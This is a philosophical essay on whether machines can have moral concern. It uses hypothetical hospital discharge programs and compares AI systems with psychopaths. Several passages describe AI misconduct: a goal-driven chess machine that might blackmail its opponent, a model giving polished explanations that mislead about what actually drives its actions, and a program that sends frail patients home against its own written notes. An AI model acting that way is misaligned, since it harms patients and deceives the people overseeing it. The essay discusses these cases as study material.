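Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, call the choice between safety and morality a false dichotomy. They describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. A safe robot might never push anyone into a river, but it also won't pull anyone out. A robotic triage nurse with too little medicine has to decide whose safety comes first. And a robot designed only for safety will try to make a patient take her pills even when she refuses them.

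The hospital has problems of all three kinds. The program could do harm by not alerting anyone when a patient it has kept in gets worse. The beds that version 2 counts matter because someone with pneumonia may be waiting on a trolley for one, and his safety has to be weighed against the woman's. She might also understand the risk and want to go home anyway, and a program designed only to keep her safe might never let her leave.

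I think Formosa and Ryan are right that safety does not cover everything a discharge planner has to consider. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that, conversely, an AI system governed by moral rules need not be safe, and that we should favour safety when it conflicts with those rules.

Formosa and Ryan recommend building a moral machine only where handing the judgement to a person is impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. A self-driving car about to crash has no time to consult anybody, but a hospital discharge can wait ten minutes for a doctor. So they would probably agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that the hospital should leave the decision to a doctor. The two pairs would still disagree about what is wrong with version 3, though neither complaint is that it doesn't care. Formosa and Ryan would say that it lacks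 a moral skill the decision calls for, whereas van Wynsberghe and Robbins would say that a machine should never have been given the decision.

### Language models

Many of the older schemes suit machines whose rules a programmer can read. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns patterns from huge amounts of text, and nobody can work out its reasons by reading its billions of parameters. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that it is a mistake to demand full transparency or strict predictability from such a system. He also thinks that accounts of moral competence such as Graff's require too much of the machine's inner workings. He asks instead whether the system's behaviour reliably approximates what a human moral agent would do. He assumes that the system only simulates moral agency and has no real understanding.

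Brophy proposes ten criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks of the system |
|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Outputs within the range that people could ethically defend |
| Context sensitivity | Responses that fit the morally relevant details of the case |
| Normative integrity | Steady fidelity to a set of values, despite biased training data |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledgement of reasonable disagreement and uncertainty |
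| Systemic resilience | Good conduct under attack, stress or unexpected inputs |
| Trustworthiness | A record on the other criteria that justifies relying on it |
| Corrigibility | Reliable improvement when people correct it |
| Partial transparency | Useful, if incomplete, insight into how it decides |
| Functional autonomy | Competent handling of moral tasks without constant supervision |
| Moral imagination | Sound responses to new dilemmas, and ideally criticism of bad norms |

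Brophy illustrates moral imagination with Huckleberry Finn. A model trained on texts from the American South before the Civil War might condemn Huck for helping Jim escape from slavery, but Brophy thinks a good model should endorse Huck's action. Brophy admits that many of these capacities are hard to measure and that current tools cannot guarantee them.

Suppose a language model writes version 2's notes. The notes could do well on context sensitivity and several other criteria, but the discharges fail moral concordance. Brophy considers how a system acts as well as what it writes, so version 2 fails. He can therefore judge a machine that lacks moral concern to be deficient in moral competence, as long as competence means reliable performance.

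Partial transparency causes more difficulty. Brophy knows that a model's explanation may not describe what actually produced its output, but he accepts it as "sound confabulation" if it is a coherent and ethically well-reasoned justification. Version 2 doesn't meet even that standard, because its notes give reasons against what it does. But suppose a more polished program discharges the woman to free a bed, then writes a thoughtful paragraph about her independence and the comfort of her own home. That paragraph might count as sound, but it would mislead the ward about what will happen to the next patient, who may hate the idea of going home.

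Brophy considers the objection that all this is "moral fakery", like an actor playing a virtuous man. He replies that people often make up their reasons afterwards too, and that deployment should depend on whether the system acts acceptably. The comparison with people has limited force, since a nurse's invented reasons are also a poor guide to what she will do next. His point about deployment is better, because a hospital choosing between two programs should take the one that protects patients, even if both are faking.

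The philosopher Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu (2025) makes a similar separation within Kant's ethics. Under Kant's first formula, we should act only on a maxim, or principle of action, that we could also will as a universal law. Sanwoolu argues that an AI system could form and test maxims this way without being a moral agent. She uses this formula because the others make demands about rational wills that a machine can't meet, and she follows interpreters who think all the formulas give the same results. Applying Kant's ethics also requires judgement about which facts matter in a particular case. Sanwoolu suggests that transformers, the networks on which language models run, do an equivalent job because they are sensitive to context. That is a large step, since a model could register that the woman lives alone and draw no moral conclusion from it.

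Sanwoolu told Niccum (2025), in *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*, "I concede AI systems are nonmoral agents," and compared them to children who copy honest behaviour before they are fully formed moral agents. In her paper, she treats software much as Sison and Redín treat the cash machine. It can perform correctly or incorrectly, but we wouldn't necessarily call what it does moral or immoral. A grocer who has kept his prices fair for so long that he does it automatically still acts morally, because he can deliberate.

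Sanwoolu's view gives an odd result for the discharge program. Suppose the hospital specified that the program must act only on maxims that pass Kant's test. A maxim of sending helpless patients home whenever beds run short would presumably fail, since nobody could will to be treated that way when helpless. A program that acted on this maxim would break a moral principle, but Sanwoolu would call its performance incorrect, not immoral. This is consistent, because a program can break a moral principle without being a moral agent. Whether being incorrect by a moral principle makes the program morally deficient then depends largely on how much we want "morally deficient" to imply.

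### Versions 2 and 3 beside an agent that cares

Suppose the improved version 3, with its few thousand good rules, makes exactly the same discharges over a year as a nurse who cares about her patients. The two get the same grade under Floridi and Sanders's threshold and under Brophy's moral concordance. Moor would put the nurse in a higher class because she is conscious and has free will, which he doesn't try to infer from her discharges.

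Better tests can detect some of what is missing. If the observables include version 2's notes, the hospital can set a threshold that forbids writing that a patient should stay and then discharging her. Version 2 violates this threshold, but version 1 doesn't because it writes no notes. The threshold captures the contradiction that people find disturbing in version 2. But a caring nurse would also violate it if she wrote the right note and then signed the wrong form because she was exhausted.

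Engineers can also test version 3 by changing its circumstances. If the hospital deletes the program's rules, the program will send the woman home the next morning, whereas the nurse would object if told to do so. This difference in behaviour matters to anyone deciding how far to rely on the program. Engineers could reduce it by adding rules against unsafe changes to the rules, and in principle they could continue until no test anyone had thought of could distinguish the program from the nurse. Some people would say that the program then cared, because caring is just a very wide and stable disposition to protect others. Others would say that it still felt nothing for the woman and so did not care about her. Carissa Véliz, for instance, argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient.

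## What moral concern would require of a machine

Even if no test could distinguish a program from a caring nurse, whether the program really cared would depend on what caring is. Anyone who accuses a machine of lacking moral concern therefore needs some idea of what a machine with moral concern would be like.

### Feeling, wanting and endorsing

A nurse might keep the woman with the new hip in hospital because he cares about her. On one account, his concern is something he feels. He winces at the thought of her lying on her kitchen floor, and would feel guilty if he sent her home and she fell. Véliz (2021) defends a version of this account in *Moral zombies*, arguing that only something with *sentience*, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, can value or care.

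Another account, which the philosopher Nomy Arpaly developed in *Unprincipled Virtue* and, with Timothy Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, treats concern as a kind of desire. A desire is *intrinsic* when someone wants a thing for its own sake. The nurse wants the woman to be safe, and would want it even if no fine were at stake. Such a desire usually brings feelings, but it also shows in what he does, notices and learns. He sees that she grips the bed rail when she stands, although nobody told him to look. After one patient falls at home, he starts asking the others about their stairs. For Arpaly and Schroeder, to want something intrinsically is, roughly, to treat it as a reward, so that one learns from getting or missing it and behaves differently later.

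On a third account, moral concern requires *endorsement*, the acceptance of moral reasons as one's own. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, illustrates it with MU14, a maintenance robot at a military base. A colleague, Frank, is blocking a doorway and won't move. MU14 believes that tasering Frank would clear the doorway, but also that it would be morally impermissible. MU14 is a candidate for praise because it further believes that it is good to accept this moral belief as a valid verdict on the plan. If it held back only because it feared punishment, Frank would be just as safe, but the robot would not have endorsed the moral belief. Podschwadek leaves open whether such a robot would be conscious.

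Version 2 of the hospital program could print a sentence matching each of MU14's beliefs and still send the woman home. That would not be endorsement, because holding the further belief means letting the moral belief guide action. Podschwadek also grants that beliefs alone may be unable to move anyone to act. A belief represents how the world is, but to act, MU14 also needs a state that, like a desire, moves it to change the world. So the endorsement account must include something from the desire account or a substitute for it.

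Arpaly's best-known example, Huckleberry Finn, shows how the two accounts differ. Huck sincerely believes that he is doing wrong when he helps Jim escape. On her reading, he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, although he could never have put it that way. Huck endorses the rule he breaks, so if he cares about Jim, concern does not require endorsement. Endorsement also does not guarantee much warmth, since a robot could accept the rule against tasering colleagues as binding in itself and take no further interest in Frank. The robot would have moral concern in the sense of being moved by right and wrong, but Frank might reasonably want more than that from a friend.

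Version 3 causes trouble for the desire account. Its deduction for discharging people over eighty who live alone is not a means to anything else in the program. If a desire is just whatever steers behaviour, version 3 seems to desire something for its own sake, and the desire is rather kind. Arpaly and Schroeder can answer that version 3 has too little of the pattern. It does not look for signs of danger, it learns nothing when a patient falls, and it makes no deduction for discharging a frail man of seventy-nine. The content is wrong as well, since the rule concerns being over eighty and living alone, while the nurse's desire concerns the patient herself. The hospital has no program that searches for risks nobody has listed, learns from each bad discharge and protects patients of any age, but such a program would be much harder to dismiss.

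The endorsement account creates a problem for anyone who wants to build a caring machine. If MU14 can accept moral rules for reasons, it can also reject them for reasons, and Podschwadek thinks a clever robot might soon find such reasons. Moral rules conflict, and they do not cover some unusual cases. A robot that noticed this might improve its rules, improvise, or abandon morality. Its makers could keep it from abandoning morality by fixing its rules so that reflection could not change them, but then it would be good only in the sense that a sharp knife is good, and it would not deserve praise.

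### The argument from moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no conscious experience. Véliz asks us to imagine moral zombies, which give to charity, betray their friends and apologise exactly as people do, but feel nothing. Like hurricanes, these zombies could do good and harm, but Véliz thinks we cannot make sense of them as moral agents. Algorithms are partial zombies, since they do some of what people do and, she assumes, feel none of it.

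1. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
2. Whatever cannot feel cannot value anything.
3. Whatever values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, and so is not autonomous in the sense that matters to morality.
4. Whatever has never felt pleasure or pain cannot understand what it is to harm someone, and so is not accountable to others.
5. A moral agent must be autonomous and accountable.
6. Therefore algorithms are not moral agents.

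Véliz admits that she cannot prove premise 1, but adds that she cannot prove it of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on those who think that algorithms feel. Barrow (2022), in *Moral Zombies*, a summary of Véliz's paper, replies that rocks do not affect people's lives without human help. That difference makes a mistake about sentience more serious, but it does not make an algorithm more likely to feel. The premise is safe for the three hospital programs, which by stipulation care about nothing. It is less safe as a claim about every machine anyone will ever build, because nobody can observe sentience from outside, and Véliz allows that caution may be warranted if machines come to resemble us closely.

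The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Véliz writes that for a machine that feels nothing, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one counts. This describes version 3 accurately. She draws on Hume to argue that no machine without feeling could do better. He held that beliefs alone never move us to act morally and that we need passions too. But many of Hume's present-day followers would agree with him about this and still deny that a passion has to be felt.

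Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an agent without consciousness could want other people to be well off. On a popular view, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, and it need not come with any particular feeling. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without longing for it. Some theories define desire by pleasure, but Semler objects that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, the two must be distinct. An agent without consciousness might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, because it would not enjoy satisfying them.

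The teacher's case shows that a desire can be present without being felt at the time, but not that something with no feelings could want anything for its own sake. The teacher has had feelings all her life, and would probably be annoyed if somebody hid the marker. Semler also argues that most philosophers reject the idea that people help others only for the sake of pleasant feelings, so moral motivation must be possible without them. But the nurse's distress at the thought of the fall could be part of his caring, even though he isn't aiming to relieve that distress.

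Véliz's argument also has a gap here. She describes convincingly how feelings teach human beings what matters, for instance when we flinch at the idea of injuring someone because we remember pain. This explains how people come to value things, but her argument also needs to rule out other ways of coming to value them, and it doesn't. So the premise is unproven, but so is the claim that an agent could understand morality without consciousness. No such agent exists, and Semler concedes that the case for one is partly speculative.

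Premise 3 is easier to accept, provided that "value" covers whatever makes a consideration matter to an agent. Véliz reviews eight meanings that philosophers have given to autonomy and keeps two that bear on moral agency, governing oneself and responding to reasons. A robot may offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, but on her account the stranger's aching arms are not a reason for the robot, which is following an instruction. In her real example, American for-profit colleges have used algorithms to find customers in the poorest postal codes, including people whose searches suggest post-traumatic stress. Such an algorithm can't consider whether this is decent or choose to stop.

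She adds that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons. This was truer of the software she had in mind in 2021 than of a current chatbot, which will often change its answer when a user gives it an argument. The two sides dispute whether the argument is then a reason *for the chatbot*. Semler would say that an argument could be a reason for some future machine, if it believed that helping was right and wanted to do what was right.

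In support of premise 4, Véliz imagines a moral zombie standing on someone's foot. The victim says that it hurts, and the zombie steps off. If the zombie has never felt pain, it is unclear that it moved for the reason the victim gave. Véliz requires only some acquaintance with pleasure and pain, not that we share every experience. A person who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

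Semler replies that we mostly think about other people's pain from the outside. Someone can know that people want pain to stop, that it changes how they behave and that causing it is bad, without knowing how it feels. We can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like. A woman who has only been sad now and then may annoy a depressed friend by claiming to understand. These examples weaken the idea that we understand others by extending our own experience to them. But everyone in them has felt something, so the examples don't show that a being that had felt nothing would understand enough.

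Véliz defends premise 5 partly by its practical consequences. If people blame algorithms, she argues, those who designed and installed them will escape blame and grow reckless. This is a good reason for a hospital not to close an incident by recording it as "computer error", but it is not evidence about what moral agency is. Blaming an algorithm also need not excuse the people responsible for it. When managers knowingly hire a cruel nurse, both they and the nurse are at fault.

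Véliz thinks that nothing could work out what to do from ethical principles without sentience. If the whole argument works, two of James Moor's four classes, explicit and full ethical agents, merge into one. The improved version 3, which reasons about frailty and risk, would then be an elaborate safety device.

### Setting the conditions aside

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) recommend that philosophers stop looking for the conditions a machine must meet to be a moral agent, and ask instead how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume one, such as holding someone responsible. Behdadi and Munthe describe a stalled debate between a "standard" view, which requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness, and a "functionalist" view, which requires only the right behaviour. The two sides use their central terms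 so differently that it is often unclear whether they disagree, and neither view helps people decide what to do with an actual machine.

In the hospital, this would mean asking whether a program should sign discharges, who has to explain a bad one, and who apologises to the family. Véliz finds the proposal unsatisfying. She says people have practical reasons for wanting to know whether machines are moral agents, because if machines are not, somebody else has to answer for what they do.

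The proposal works well for signing discharges, because a hospital can decide whether to let a program sign them from the program's record and the doctors' workload, without any theory of concern. It works less well for the apology, because a family wants an apology to come from someone who regrets what happened. The hospital therefore cannot decide whether to let a program apologise without some view about whether a program can regret anything. The charge that a machine does not care is also a claim about the machine, and no policy can make it true or false.

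### Ratings and commitments in language models

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) argues against her that consciousness is not necessary for moral agency, so an AI system could in principle be a moral agent. But Semler holds that the systems of January 2025 were not agents of the relevant kind, because they lacked beliefs, desires and intentions, and that they also had very little moral competence. Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also be responsible for those actions. A machine could therefore do wrong without deserving blame, though existing systems are neither kind of agent on this view.

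Part of the case concerns how developers train chatbots. People rank a chatbot's possible answers, a separate model learns to predict the rankings, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Semler argues that even if such a system acts for reasons, its reasons concern what people prefer. It refuses a sexist request because raters marked down sexist answers, not because of what makes those answers wrong, and it would have produced them if raters had marked them up.

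Children also learn much of their morality from the approval of adults, and would have learned worse morality from worse adults. We don't conclude that they can only ever care about approval, because how a disposition began does not settle what it responds to now. A better sign of moral concern would be whether a system goes against its raters when they are wrong, as Huck goes against the morality of his town, because of what is at stake for the person it is dealing with. Semler's low estimate of moral competence may also soon be out of date, but the question about ratings arises for any system trained on them.

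*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, June 2026) takes a stricter view of language models. It starts from *intentionality*, the property thoughts have of being about something. When a man sees a dog and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", his thought is about the dog and means something to him. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls the man's kind of intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived, and classes language models' intentionality as derived too.

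He then argues that moral responsibility requires commitments, and that only an agent with intrinsic intentionality can have them. Such an agent can regard its actions as its own. A woman who promises to visit her brother can later see that she has failed, and can defend or regret it. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word and usually picks among them partly at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, but Keshet thinks this variation is no more a choice than a roll of dice. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later write a justification for breaking them, without having to reconcile the two.

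A functionalist would reply that a mental state is whatever plays the right role among inputs, other states and behaviour. If a model's internal states played the role that beliefs and commitments play in us, they would be beliefs and commitments. Describing the underlying arithmetic would not disprove this, just as describing neurons does not disprove that people have beliefs. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to the system. This does not address the stronger version of the objection, which also concerns how the inner states are organised. To meet it, he would have to show either that language models lack the right organisation or that no organisation would be enough.

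His paper does some of the first. He says that models learn to predict human text without ever sampling their own output, and so have no contact with what the words refer to, and that adding images and sound has helped only a little. But this description of training is incomplete for chatbots, because the later stage that Semler describes scores the model's own answers. That stage may not give the model's words any meaning of their own, but an argument based only on text prediction leaves out part of how a chatbot came to behave as it does.

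### Does version 2 believe what it writes?

*Motivational internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is at least somewhat moved not to do it. If a man says that eating meat is wrong but orders steak every night without any reluctance, internalists would say that he doesn't really think it is wrong, and is probably repeating what other people call wrong. *Externalism* is the view that a sincere moral judgement need not motivate, so the man may believe what he says and simply not care. Philosophers call someone who makes moral judgements but is wholly unmoved by them an *amoralist*.

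Version 2's notes do not motivate it at all, so internalism implies that it makes no moral judgement when it calls the discharge wrong. Its note is like a sentence copied from a textbook, correct and useful to a doctor who reads it. The comparison with someone acting against conscience would then fail completely. Version 2 would also be much closer to version 1 than it looked, because neither judges that anything is wrong, even though version 2 writes notes that say so. A critic who had cleared version 2 of poor judgement because its notes were true would have to take that back.

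If externalism is true, version 2 could know it is doing wrong and not care. But externalism implies only that moral judgement is possible without motivation, not that version 2 makes judgements. Keshet would deny that the notes of a program built on a language model mean anything to the program, and an externalist can agree with him. So a critic who wants to call version 2 an amoralist has to defend externalism and show that the note expresses a judgement.

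A small change to the code shows how little motivation internalism requires. Suppose a free bed is worth ten points on a busy day and nothing on a quiet one, and a programmer adds a line that deducts one point whenever a discharge is marked as wrong in the notes. On a busy day the program still sends the woman home, for a net gain of nine points. On a quiet day it keeps her in, because discharging her would lose a point. If a deduction counts as motivation, the program's assessment now motivates it a little. Internalists hold only that a judgement brings some motivation with it, so they need not accept the odd conclusion that one line of code turned the program's notes into sincere moral convictions. Véliz would say that nothing morally relevant had changed, because the program still felt nothing.

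Some internalists claim only that a moral judgement moves people in so far as they are rational. Their example is someone so depressed that she knows she ought to ring her mother but feels no pull to do it. On this view, version 2 could be making moral judgements and failing to act on them, and its fault would be a kind of irrationality. But the depressed woman was once moved by such thoughts and may be again, whereas version 2 has never been connected to its own notes.

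### Ill will and missing good will

The hospital programs bear the woman no malice, but Arpaly and Schroeder hold that wrongdoing can show either ill will or a deficiency of good will. In a passage that Véliz quotes, Arpaly describes ill will as "responsiveness to sinister reasons", and the deficiency as "obliviousness or indifference to morally relevant factors". A nurse shows ill will if he discharges the woman because he enjoys frightening old people. If he discharges her because he wants to leave work, and never wonders who will be at her home when she arrives, he wishes her no harm, but most people would still think badly of him.

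None of the programs shows ill will, because counting beds is not a sinister reason. Version 1 could be called oblivious and version 2 indifferent, which are words for deficient good will, but both words also apply to a flood. The careless nurse has a will, in the sense that he wants things and acts to get them, but it lacks concern for his patients. Versions 1 and 2 want nothing, so they have no will that could lack concern, just as a man without a bank account has no balance that could be low. Véliz's conclusion that algorithms act from neither good will nor ill will therefore seems right for these two versions.

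The programs are not morally deficient, because they have no will at all and there is no good argument that a discharge program ought to have one. Whether they once had a will and lost it is irrelevant, since a man who had never cared about anyone would still be deficient in good will.

A successor to version 2 might lack this protection if it wanted empty beds in the full sense Arpaly and Schroeder describe. It would search for ways to empty them and learn which patients leave without a fuss, giving no weight to the patients' welfare. If desires need no feelings, as Semler argues, this machine would have a will with no good in it, and the charge of deficiency would apply to it much as it does to the careless nurse. If Véliz is right about feeling, it would have no more will than the thermometer, though it would be more dangerous. Critics who say that machines obviously cannot care, because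 they feel nothing, therefore have a weaker case for calling any machine callous than critics who think a machine could have cared.

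## The comparison with psychopaths and the question of blame

No one has built a machine that wants empty beds and gives no weight to patients, but some people pursue their own goals with very little concern for anyone else. Psychologists call people psychopaths when they combine superficial charm, lying and manipulation with a profound lack of empathy, remorse and guilt. Psychopathy comes in degrees, and less than one per cent of the population meets the usual diagnostic threshold. If some psychopaths reason well and know right from wrong but don't care, they are the closest human parallel to version 2 of the hospital program. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether to blame them, and their arguments bear on whether anyone could blame a machine.

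### What psychopaths and machines share

The press often compares AI systems to psychopaths, and one headline called all AIs psychopaths. In *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?*, the legal scholar Nerantzi (2025) asks what the comparison could mean and finds two shared properties. Psychopaths and AI systems both lack moral emotions such as guilt, remorse and compassion, along with the empathy that normally accompanies them. Both also have *instrumental rationality*, the ability to choose suitable means to an end.

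Psychopaths often read other people very well despite lacking empathy. They can work out that someone is frightened or lonely, which helps them deceive her, but they don't share the feeling. Software that detects anger in a customer's voice and replies soothingly does something similar. Nerantzi quotes Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, who wrote that he knew a whole range of emotions only through words, reading and his own immature imagination. One could describe a language model's knowledge of guilt in almost the same way, except that the model has no imagination.

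Nerantzi compares "subclinical" psychopaths with machines that engineers design to choose whatever action best achieves an assigned goal. If the goal were to win at chess, such a machine might blackmail its opponent. The standard checklist for psychopathy, devised by the psychologist Robert Hare, has twenty items, some about callousness and manipulation and others about impulsiveness and crime. Subclinical psychopaths score high on the callous items and only a little high on the rest. They plan carefully and may do well in white-collar jobs, especially in finance.

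She does not claim that machines are literally psychopaths, and says the two lack moral emotions for different reasons. A psychopath is a conscious human who could in principle have felt guilt, whereas nobody has shown that any AI system is conscious or can feel anything. She adds that machines choose only how to reach a goal and cannot reassess the goal itself.

Even with these caveats, the comparison fits version 2 imperfectly. Nerantzi calls both psychopaths and AI agents rational calculators of their own interest, but version 2 has no interests of its own. In humans, too, emotional coldness accompanies good planning less reliably than the comparison suggests. Nerantzi herself describes the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patient Elliot, who became emotionally numb after a brain tumour and surgery, then took foolish risks and could hardly choose a doctor's appointment. The philosopher Neil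 Levy, in *Psychopaths and blame* (2013), mentions an imprisoned psychopath who planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect but had no qualifications for any of these jobs. Subclinical psychopaths may well avoid such problems, but most research on psychopaths and morality concerns other people, mainly prisoners and students.

### Whether the appearance of emotion is enough

In 2010 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh also used the word "psychopathic" for robots. He argued that if morality depends on emotions, robots without feelings can at most follow rules, as version 3 does. Such "psychopathic" robots would seem dangerous because they would lack full moral agency. But he argued that instead of giving robots real feelings, engineers might one day build "quasi-moral" robots, which learn to appear to have emotions and be fully moral. He thought this was less of a problem than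 it first seems, because human morality relies on appearances too. For example, a patient trusts a nurse who looks worried without being able to check what the nurse feels.

But a charming psychopath already appears to have emotions. Nerantzi suspects that people fear psychopaths and AIs partly because both can fake feelings. A nurse's worried face is useful to a patient because most people who look worried are worried, and worried people check on you again later. Version 2 would still send the woman home even if the hospital gave it a gentle voice and a sad expression.

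Coeckelbergh can reply that a robot that discharges the patient does not appear fully moral, however sad it looks, because its appearance would have to include what it does over a long time and in many situations. This reading makes his proposal much more plausible, but the emotional display then contributes little to the patient's safety. The improved version 3, with its thousands of good rules, would protect her just as well without a face. The display might matter more to a lonely patient who wants company, but it is also most likely to mislead that kind of patient.

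### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Version 2 writes that the discharge is wrong and then carries it out. Whether any human is in a similar position depends partly on what psychopaths understand.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave imprisoned psychopaths a task that researchers had first used with children. It contrasts *moral* transgressions, such as hitting someone, with *conventional* ones, such as talking in class. The main question is whether the act would be acceptable if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it but hitting is not. The psychopaths in Blair's small sample did not reliably distinguish the two kinds. In related work from the same year, some psychopaths said that hitting a child and making her cry was wrong because it was not socially acceptable.

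Nerantzi takes these findings to mean that psychopaths treat every wrong as a breach of convention. But Levy points out that Blair's participants made the opposite mistake. They tended to say that no transgression would be acceptable, no matter who allowed it, which is what most people say about moral wrongs. Blair's explanation was that prisoners hoping for early release wanted to show how seriously they now took all rules. That may be right, but a critic could equally conclude that psychopaths regard all rules as moral ones.

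Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, used a forced-choice test to try to remove the incentive to look reformed. The 109 participants, imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, knew that exactly half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, so they gained nothing by condemning everything. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well they sorted the acts. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

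Levy thinks the new format changed what the task measured. Blair had asked prisoners for their own view, but in the forced-choice version participants had to predict how most people would classify each act. An anthropologist can predict which acts a community will condemn without believing that any of them is wrong. Telling participants that half the acts belonged in each category also made the task easier. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in performance, as one would expect if clever participants were working out how other people use moral words. He adds that the emotional part of the psychopathy score predicted worse performance, although the total score did not.

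His objection weakens the forced-choice result as evidence of moral knowledge, but it doesn't make Blair's result more reliable. It also explains why we would learn little about version 2 from the task. A program that can write a correct note about the discharge could probably sort the acts correctly too, and we still wouldn't know whether it accepted any of the rules.

Some philosophers also doubt the moral/conventional distinction itself. Levy notes that boxers can waive the rule against punching them, although it is surely a moral rule, and that a painful pinch may be less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. Shoemaker (2011), in *Psychopathy, Responsibility, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, argues that the distinction cannot support the conclusions theorists have drawn from it about whether psychopaths are responsible.

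Studies using other tasks have found only small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They left out the moral/conventional task and looked at two others. In one, people decide whether to harm one person to save several. In the other, they rank reasons for acting in a dilemma, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. Psychopathy had a correlation of .16 with unusual decisions and .10 with less developed reasoning. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounts for about 2.6% of the variation in decisions and 1% in reasoning. Even the larger figure is doubtful evidence of moral ignorance, because the "unusual" decision is to sacrifice one person for several, which many utilitarian philosophers would also do.

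Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other offenders and healthy people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* describes an experiment that comes closer to version 2. In it, 102 students read a set of dilemmas and said both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to do the harmful act that saved more people, but no more likely to call it acceptable. However, the experiment relied on the students' own reports of what they would do and of their psychopathic traits. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of 60 offenders, total psychopathy score had no meaningful link with moral decisions, although separate components of psychopathy did.

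It is therefore uncertain whether psychopaths fail to see that another person's pain counts against an act, or see this but are not moved by it. Both may be true to some extent. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. So nobody has clearly established that psychopaths fully understand morality and are indifferent to it. We know much more about how version 2 works, since anyone can read in its code that the note has no effect on the discharge.

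### The case for excusing psychopaths

In *Legal Responsibility*, Shaw sets out the usual argument for excusing psychopaths. If moral understanding requires certain emotions, and responsibility requires moral understanding, then people who cannot have those emotions are not responsible for what they do. Levy, Jeanette Kennett and others have defended versions of this argument. Courts generally reject it, because insanity law mainly covers people who are deluded or don't know what they are doing, and psychopaths usually do know.

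Levy's argument allows that psychopaths may know the rules. He claims that blame depends partly on what the agent intended and which considerations he was aware of. An agent is open to serious blame if he notices a moral reason and ignores it, but deserves much less if he never sees it as a moral reason. Levy thinks the psychopath is in the second position even when he knows that his victim is suffering, because, like the anthropologist, he knows which acts the community forbids but does not feel bound by its rules.

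To support this, Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks a local rule by failing to help catch an escaped slave. Nobody should condemn him for that. But when he breaks a real moral rule, he sees it the same way, as one more rule that other people happen to accept. Levy concludes that the psychopath's ignorance seems to excuse him.

This example is less persuasive than it looks. Failing to hunt a slave is not wrong, so the psychopath needs no excuse for it and his ignorance is irrelevant. But beating somebody up is wrong, so we still have to ask whether his ignorance excuses him. Both cases look the same to him, but that does not settle the question, because a defender of blame may say that his failure to see any difference is what is wrong with him.

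Levy's second argument concerns what it is to harm a person. People have plans that stretch years ahead, and killing someone destroys those plans as well as causing pain. Levy cites evidence that some psychopaths have trouble imagining their own past and future. If they barely understand what it is to have a life with plans in it, he argues, they cannot fully intend to destroy one. One psychopath said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. On Levy's view, this man's intention was closer to that of someone who harms an animal than to that of an ordinary murderer.

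Levy admits that the second argument may not apply to successful psychopaths, who seem to plan well enough. It therefore does the least to excuse the psychopaths whom Nerantzi compares with machines. Overall, he concludes that many psychopaths deserve less blame than other offenders and that a few may deserve none.

### The case for blaming them

A different tradition, influenced by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that a person's disregard for others can deserve blame even if he could never have felt otherwise. Scanlon considers someone who cannot see why the fact that an act would injure another person should count against it. Such a person, he writes, "still holds that this doesn't count against it". Matthew Talbert argues similarly that psychopaths' behaviour reveals a commitment to rejecting moral reasons, and that we can blame them for this attitude.

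These philosophers disagree with Levy's side partly because they think of blame differently. If blame exposes people to resentment and punishment, it seems unfair to blame someone who could not understand what he morally ought to do. If blame is a demand that someone justify how he treated us, then to be open to blame he needs only the general ability to act for reasons and explain them. Psychopaths have that ability. A con man can explain that he chose an elderly widow because she was lonely and had savings, and the explanation makes his conduct look worse.

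Scanlon's view rightly implies that if a psychopath robs the woman with the new hip, she has reason to object to how little weight he gave her interests, even if a brain scan explains why he gave them so little. It is less clear that she should address her objection to him if he could never understand it. The case for blame is strongest where a psychopath understands that other people have their own reasons to object to being hurt, but treats this only as an obstacle to his plans.

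### Blaming version 2

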